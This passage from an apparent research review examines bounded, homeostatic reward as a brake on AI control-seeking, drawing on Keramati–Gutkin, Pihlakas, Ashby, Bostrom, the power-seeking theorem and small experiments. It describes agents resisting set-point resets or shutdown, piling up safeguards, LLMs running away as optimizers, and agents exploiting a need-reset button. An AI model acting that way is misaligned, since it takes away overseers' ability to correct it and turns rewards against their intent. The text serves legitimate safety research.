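where hᵢ is the present value of quantity i, h*ᵢ is its set point, and n and m are numbers that shape the curve. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive, r = D(before) − D(after).

With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single quantity is the square of its deviation. An animal that is 3 units short of glucose has a drive of 9. If it eats one unit at a time, the first is worth 5, the second 3 and the third 1. A fourth unit takes it past the set point and is worth −1. Food is therefore worth more to a hungrier animal, and eating past the set point is punishing. If the animal is also 3 units short of water, the first unit of food is worth only 2.9, because thirst accounts for much of the drive. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that animals behave this way.

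They also note that the drive can be read as surprise, −ln p(H), where p(H) is the probability of finding the animal in state H. A squared drive corresponds to a bell curve around the set point, as with the room at 20 degrees. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* also connects physiological drive to surprise. The curve is fixed, like a prior preference, whereas a SMiRL agent's density model changes with the agent's experience.

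When the rewards over an episode are added up without discounting, every drive level except the first and last cancels out, so the total is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. The hungry animal can therefore never collect more than 9, whereas an agent rewarded for each paperclip it makes has no such limit.

Without discounting, however, the path doesn't affect the total reward. Suppose one animal goes from 3 units short to 2, 1 and 0, for rewards of 5, 3 and 1. Another goes from 3 short to 5 short, back to 3 and then to 0, for rewards of −16, 16 and 9. Both total 9, though the second animal came closer to starving. At a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 8.5 and 5.7, so the direct path earns more. Keramati and Gutkin prove that with any discounting, the behaviour that maximizes reward also minimizes the discounted sum of deviations.

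That proof supports both sides. The total reward has a ceiling, but the agent is also minimizing all its future deviations. An animal at its set point can't gain reward by moving closer to it, yet still has a reason to prevent the next deviation. Keramati and Gutkin present this as a strength of their theory, since animals eat before they run short and shiver at a signal that cold is coming. They add that their theory allows an animal to learn to press a lever for warmth when it gets such a signal, which would give it control over its surroundings before it needs warmth.

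### Several goals that can each be satisfied

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that designers should build AI systems with many goals of this bounded kind. His simplest formula is

reward = −Σ wᵢ (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²,

where wᵢ is the weight of goal i. Suppose a person should have three meals and three drinks a day. If we simply add up meals and drinks, six meals with nothing to drink scores 6, the same as three of each. Under the formula with equal weights, the first plan scores −18 and the second 0. Going to an extreme on one goal can't make up for neglecting another.

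Pihlakas draws several conclusions about safety from this. An agent that has to make 100 paperclips makes them and stops, since the 101st would lower its reward. Extreme effort on one goal is hard to justify because it pulls the agent away from its other targets. If the designer lets the targets change, the agent has little reason to plan far ahead or to resist a person who resets them. One of the goals can also be to avoid harming the people in charge.

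The claim about resetting depends on how the agent values the future. Suppose a heating agent has a set point of 20 degrees and someone is about to turn the dial to 16. If the agent judges the coming hours by today's set point, the change adds 4² = 16 to its loss every hour, so it has a reason to lock the dial. If it judges each hour by whatever the dial shows then, it has no reason to resist the change. But in a room at 14 degrees, it could reduce its loss as much by getting the dial turned to 14 as by heating the room. Pihlakas says that an agent should neither resist such changes nor bring them about, and he lists the details as future work.

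Bounded goals can also lead to unbounded effort when two agents try to keep the same quantity at different levels. If a heater runs whenever a room is below 22 degrees and a cooler runs whenever it is above 18, both run at full power at 20 and neither reaches its target. Pihlakas suggests that some system of authority would have to settle such conflicts.

His most important concession is that goals that serve other goals, such as accumulating money or "building guarantees against future risks", can remain unbounded. He expects them to become safer alongside bounded goals and to have diminishing returns.

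### How many responses a regulator needs

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby worked out a lower limit on the control that steadiness requires, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His law of requisite variety relates three quantities: the disturbances D, the regulator's responses R and the outcomes E that the regulator tries to keep steady. In terms of entropy,

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R | D) − H(R).

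H(R | D) measures how much the responses still vary when we know the disturbance. If a regulator always responds the same way to the same disturbance, H(R | D) is zero and the law becomes H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

The inequality holds provided that two different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the regulator gives them the same response. For any fixed response, the outcomes then vary exactly as much as the disturbances do, so the regulator can make the outcomes less varied only by matching its response to the disturbance.

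Suppose a television's volume jumps to one of 16 equally likely levels, a disturbance of 4 bits. A remote control with only four correction settings can supply at most 2 bits of response, so the volume in the room keeps at least 2 bits of entropy. With 16 settings, the viewer can hold the volume constant. Random corrections, chosen without hearing the volume, don't help, because H(R | D) then equals H(R), where R is the setting and D is the disturbance, and the lower bound returns to 4 bits.

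If the television got worse and jumped among 1,024 levels, the viewer would need 10 bits of responses to hold it steady. But greater variety in the disturbances doesn't always require more control. Pulling out the plug produces silence whatever the volume was, so one response gives the same outcome for every disturbance and the condition fails. Closing a soundproof door does the same. Ashby contrasted the tortoise's shell, which blocks blows, with the skill of a fencer, who has to answer each one.

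The law therefore applies fully to stabilizing, but an agent can avoid it by blocking or disabling. An agent that stabilizes needs more responses as its world grows more disorderly. Under the law, once its responses match the disturbances, adding more does not make it steadier, so only new kinds of disturbance can justify further control.

### Safeguards that pile up

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an agent with a limited goal can keep acting even after it has reached that goal. His example is an AI system whose goal is to make a million paperclips. After making them, it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it could slightly raise its probability of success by counting again, then by building better instruments for counting. The goal doesn't specify when to stop. The argument is stronger for a goal of keeping something steady,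 because the agent has to keep succeeding.

If an agent's arrangements have a 99% chance of surviving each year, they have about a 60% chance of surviving 50 years (0.99⁵⁰). A safeguard that cuts the annual risk tenfold raises that to about 95%, so an agent already at its set point, with nothing currently wrong, can still gain about 35 percentage points by adding one. A second such safeguard raises the chance to 99.5%, and a third to 99.95%.

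The gains shrink but never reach zero, so an agent that loses nothing by adding safeguards keeps adding them. This changes if each safeguard has a downside. Suppose each one cuts the annual risk tenfold but lowers the agent's utility by as much as one percentage point of success would raise it.

| Horizon | No safeguard | One | Two | Three | Safeguards worth adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.999% | 0 |
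| 5 years | 95.1% | 99.5% | 99.95% | 99.995% | 1 |
| 50 years | 60.5% | 95.1% | 99.5% | 99.95% | 2 |
| 1,000 years | 0.004% | 36.8% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 3 |

If each safeguard carries a fixed penalty, the agent eventually stops adding them, and a planning horizon twenty times longer justifies only one more. An agent with a one-year horizon adds none. A discount factor of 0.98 a year corresponds to a horizon of roughly 50 years.

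With a tolerance band, the agent stops adding safeguards even earlier. If a 90% chance is good enough, it needs no safeguards for a five-year horizon, one for 50 years and two for 1,000. Bostrom replies that an agent that accepts any plan with at least a 90% chance may also accept one with a 99.999% chance, including a plan that takes over everything nearby. The band removes the reason to do more but doesn't prevent it, and the agent might choose an extreme plan simply because it thought of that plan first.

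A penalty on the agent's own effort can also be avoided. If the agent can write a program that has no such penalty, it can have the program add the extra safeguards, and the penalty in the table no longer applies. To prevent this, the agent would have to count the program's actions as its own. Pihlakas's multiple goals help here only if the program's walls and locks would disturb one of them.

The calculation also assumes that one failure is final. Homeostatic goals often allow recovery, because an animal that misses a meal can eat later. If a failure means one cold month before the agent repairs the heating, a 1% risk each year gives an expected half a cold month over 50 years. A safeguard that took up 1% of that period would take six months, far more than the half month it could save. Bostrom's argument is therefore strong where a disturbance can end the agent or make its target permanently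 unreachable, and weak where the agent can recover. A person who can switch the agent off is a disturbance of the first kind, unless the designer has ensured that being switched off does not count as a loss for the agent.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Readers often cite *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues, in support of this argument. The paper studies agents that always choose the best possible action for their reward. It proves that in many environments, most reward functions make it best to keep options open, for example by avoiding shutdown.

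A small example shows exactly what "most" means here. Suppose an agent can let someone switch it off, which leaves it in one final state, or stay on and then choose among three others. The rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. The off state has the highest reward in six of them, and staying on is best in the other 18. The theorem generalizes this count. If the long-run outcomes of one choice include a copy of the outcomes of another, and the agent hardly discounts the future, then for any reward function, at least half of the ways of reshuffling its values among the states favour the choice with more outcomes.

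The proof does not show which group a particular reward belongs to. A reward for unvarying observations might give its highest value to the off state, as one of the six orders does. The SMiRL agents that learned to lose early at Tetris behaved as if their reward were in that minority. A fixed preference for being fed falls in the majority if the off state offers no food. The theorem gives us reason to expect control-seeking when we know nothing about an agent's goal, but here we know something about it.

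It also describes only perfect choices in worlds that the agent sees completely. Training often produces imperfect choices, and the agents in this literature usually see only part of their world. In addition, when a reward depends on a density model, its value in a given state depends on the agent's history. Including the model's parameters in the state, as SMiRL does, would account for that history, but the reshuffled rewards would then mostly be for arbitrary combinations of places and memories.

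In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He defines an agent by a balance between curiosity and empowerment. In a table, he then sorts the goals that AI safety researchers expect to be useful for almost any purpose under curiosity, empowerment, or both. Acquiring resources and avoiding interference go under empowerment. These assignments are his own judgment. They show that his definition can accommodate such goals, but they aren't evidence that surprise-minimizing agents pursue them.

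### What agents with set points have done

Simulated animals provide the most direct tests of homeostatic reward. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes a series of these tests by Naoto Yoshida and colleagues. Their 2021 "neural homeostat" keeps its internal physiology stable through its actions in its environment. They distinguish direct control of the body from behavioural homeostasis, in which the agent changes its behaviour, for example by eating or drinking. Yoshida has also framed the problem as survival, with an agent that maximizes its probability of staying alive over many steps. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extends the approach to eating over long periods.

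These agents usually earn Keramati and Gutkin's reward, multiplied by a constant. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) describes the agent in this framework as having a "vulnerable" body. The simulations support the claim that a reward for inner stability can organize outward behaviour without a reward for each meal. They do not show whether a satisfied agent stops, since that would require a world where it could stockpile food or fence off the supply after eating enough. A reward for survival also resembles Bostrom's case more than Pihlakas's, because the probability of surviving many steps can always rise a little.

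Pihlakas has built tests aimed at the safety question. After proposing a set of grid worlds with bounded goals in *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024), he moved to simpler tasks in text. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, asked two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to hold a quantity near a target. At each step the model chose how much to consume, and the level H changed by

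H(next) = H + a + Δ,

where a is the amount consumed and Δ is a random whole number from −5 to 3. The model saw a reward of 1 for each unit it consumed. It also saw a penalty of 10 for each unit of distance from the target, but only when the level was more than 10 units away.

Since Δ averages −1, a model has to consume about one unit per step to keep the level steady. If it starts at the target and consumes two, the level rises by about one per step and leaves the band after about ten steps. By step 50 the level is about 50 units too high, and the model earns 2 for consumption but incurs a penalty of 500. Consistently consuming too much therefore scores badly, because the excess accumulates. Over a whole run, a model that stays in the band can consume only about ten units more than one that ends exactly on target.

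Each model had ten runs of 100 steps on each of four tasks, with the full history in view. Some runs succeeded throughout. In many others, the model behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then went wrong, long before its history filled the context window. Pihlakas and Kuriakose report that the failures followed patterns, in which a model kept increasing one quantity, neglected one of two goals, or repeated its earlier actions regardless of the results. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, add that once a model started failing this way, it usually did not recover.

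The level falls only on its own, so a model that is above target has to consume nothing and wait. Both models could do this with one quantity but had trouble with two independent quantities, even though that task is two copies of the first.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the models resemble runaway optimizers whose goal drifts towards maximizing a single number. They also say the runaway patterns could be self-imitation, with a model copying the actions in its own history, which would not require a change of goal. They evaluated the models partly by reading logs by hand, and both models date from 2024 and were small for their time. The experiment is still good evidence that writing a bounded goal into the instructions does not guarantee bounded behaviour. It is weak evidence about control-seeking, because a model that eats too much gains no influence over anything except its own level.

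Stronger models seem to hold a set point better. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) had language models control a temperature with a heater and a fan, then added a penalty for using the heater. The most capable models used the heater less and still tracked the target. A mid-range model interpreted the penalty correctly but failed to balance it against the temperature, and once tried to warm the room with the fan. The two weakest models tracked the temperature badly with or without the penalty. A safeguard that penalizes actions would therefore limit control only in a system competent enough to weigh the penalty against its goal.

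In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a ceiling on reward protects against exploitation. His agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a grid world. They also had three needs that grew over time: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. They earned a reward for lowering the sum of the squares of these needs. Each need started at 0.5, so no policy could collect more than 0.75 from them.

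Metoyer then gave the agents a button that set all their needs to zero. Without the button, 71 of 80 training runs learned to solve the task. With it, 2 of 80 did. In a second task, 20 of 20 runs succeeded without the button and 0 of 20 with it. In every layout he sampled, an agent that pressed the button once or twice and then solved the task would still have earned at least 1.46, about twice what any agent could earn without solving it, but the trained policies stayed close to random.

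The result does not contradict the mathematics, which limits what an agent can gain from the reward but does not predict what a learning algorithm will do with it. Some agents without the button also learned to drop the key and pick it up repeatedly, which relieved one need while the other two stayed high. They received less reward than an agent that solved the task.

Penalizing button presses fixed the problem. With a penalty of 0.1 points per press, the agents solved the task in every run. With a penalty of 0.01, they solved it in only 3 of 20. In a smaller version of the task, an ideal agent would stop pressing at a penalty of about 0.011, so 0.01 was slightly too small to deter even that agent. Metoyer wrote down his predictions before most of the experiments and reports in full the 9 of his 23 hypotheses that failed. He worked alone on two small tasks with one learning algorithm. The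 button also changed the agents' own needs, not their surroundings, so the experiment is about an alternative to control, like getting used to the noise.

### Control as a means and control as a drive

All the agents so far have used control for something else. Control is a means if the agent values it only for the surprise it prevents, and drops it when it no longer prevents enough to cover its cost. It is a lasting drive if the agent values it whatever it prevents. The standard example of the second is empowerment. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, define it as the most information that an agent's actions can carry about its future state:

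C(x) = max I(X; A | x) = max [ H(X | x) − H(X | A, x) ],

where x is the present state, X the future state and A the sequence of actions, and the maximum is over ways of choosing the actions. The first entropy is high when the agent can reach many different states, and the second is low when each action has a reliable effect.

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent on a grid that can move up, down, left or right. In the middle it can reach four different cells, so its empowerment over one step is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave it where it is, so it has three possible outcomes and 1.58 bits. In a locked cell one square wide, its empowerment is zero. Belikov points out that empowerment depends on the agent's position and available actions, not on its policy. An agent that seeks empowerment moves to where it has the most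 options, whether or not it then uses them.

An agent that maximizes empowerment also avoids noise, because noise makes the effects of its actions less predictable. If a patch of ice sends the agent to a random cell whichever way it steps, its empowerment there is zero. So both kinds of agent may remove a random disturbance. They differ in how they treat the variety of outcomes that the agent itself could cause.

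| What happens | Agent rewarded for predictability | Agent rewarded for empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| The shutter jams shut for good | Keeps its steady view and needs nothing more | Loses the choice between open and shut, worth 1 bit |
| The agent freezes a particle permanently | Gains, because the particle no longer adds disorder | Can no longer affect the particle |
| Someone locks the agent in a silent, empty room | Has almost the best reward it could get | Loses most of its reward |
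| The neighbour moves away | Has less use for the lock | Still values whatever the lock lets it do |

Minimizing surprise and maximizing empowerment sometimes lead to the same behaviour. Tiomkin and colleagues built a controller that balances an upside-down pendulum with no reward except empowerment. Near the upright position, small pushes can send the pendulum in very different directions. A SMiRL robot that starts on its feet also stays upright, but only an agent seeking empowerment would have a reason to get up from the floor.

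A drive for control can last without leading an agent to expand its control. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, an agent rewarded only for empowerment stayed at its starting state for 10,000 steps in all five runs. It never fell into the lava that killed other agents, but it discovered almost nothing. A version that learned its own model of the world explored the corner room where it started but never got past the narrow exit. The paper measured empowerment as control over the next step, which gave the agent no reason to cross dangerous ground for more control later. With an added reward for information gain, the agent explored most of the map and still avoided the ice after recognizing it. Of the rewards discussed here, the one used by the bandit of Hugessen and colleagues comes closest to a drive for control, because it favors a change in entropy in either direction.

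### How long a means outlasts its purpose

An agent that uses control only to avoid surprise can look for a long time as if it wants control for its own sake. Suppose the lock that keeps the neighbour out needs upkeep that adds 0.1 bits of surprise per step, and then the neighbour moves away. If he came back to find the door unlocked, the agent would have to lock him out and close the shutter again, which would add 42 bits of surprise. Upkeep therefore lowers expected surprise as long as the chance of his return at each step is above 0.1/42, or about 1 in 420.

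If the agent estimates that chance by counting, as in earlier examples, and starts a fresh count when he leaves, its estimate falls below 1 in 420 after about 420 quiet steps, and it stops maintaining the lock. If it also counts 50 reopenings from the first 1,000 steps, it maintains the lock for 20,000 steps after he leaves. At a tenth of the upkeep, each period is about ten times longer, and with no upkeep the agent never has a reason to unlock the door. If the agent can't hear whether anyone is trying the locked door, it gets no evidence that the danger has passed. The agent may therefore keep control even though it values that control only as a means.

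### Taking the disturbance away

The direct test is to train an agent amid a disturbance, remove the disturbance, and see whether the agent keeps seeking control. No one appears to have published this test with a surprise-minimizing agent. Hugessen and colleagues varied the number of butterflies between training runs, and Metoyer compared runs with and without his button, but neither study removed the butterflies or the button after an agent had learned to deal with them.

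The nearest result comes from an animal experiment that Keramati and Gutkin use to test their theory. Every day for eight days, researchers gave animals a distinctive signal and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The animals' temperature fell well below normal on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared as they learned to warm themselves at the signal. On the ninth day the signal came without the ethanol, and the animals still warmed themselves, raising their temperature above normal. After four such sessions this response had weakened, and ethanol again caused a larger drop in temperature.

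The animals' defence therefore outlasted the disturbance and then faded, as a means to an end should. Keeping it moved their bodies away from the set point, an overshoot that Keramati and Gutkin's theory predicts. Their simulated agent learns the warming response in the same way. But this defence was a change inside the body, so keeping it carried a penalty. A change to the outside world, such as a lock on a door, can be harmless to keep, so it may not fade.

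For an artificial agent, the test could use the neighbour and the lock. The researchers would train the agent until it reliably locks him out, remove him without any signal, and count how often the agent still maintains the lock. Upkeep has to have a cost, or keeping the lock would prove nothing. The agent should also be able to hear the neighbour try the door, so that silence is informative. Several comparisons are necessary:

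- A copy of the agent whose policy no longer changes. If it maintains the lock, that is only habit, since it has no way to learn that the lock is useless.
- A copy that continues to learn. If control is a means, it should give up the lock after a delay that grows as the upkeep gets cheaper.
- An agent that never had a neighbour, to measure how often agents work the lock for no reason.
- An agent with a reward for empowerment, which should maintain the lock for as long as the lock gives it a choice worth more than the upkeep.

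The researchers could also add a second door with a new lock after the neighbour has gone. If the agent keeps using only its old lock, it is slow to notice that the world has changed. If it learns to work the new lock, it is extending its control with no disturbance to guard against.
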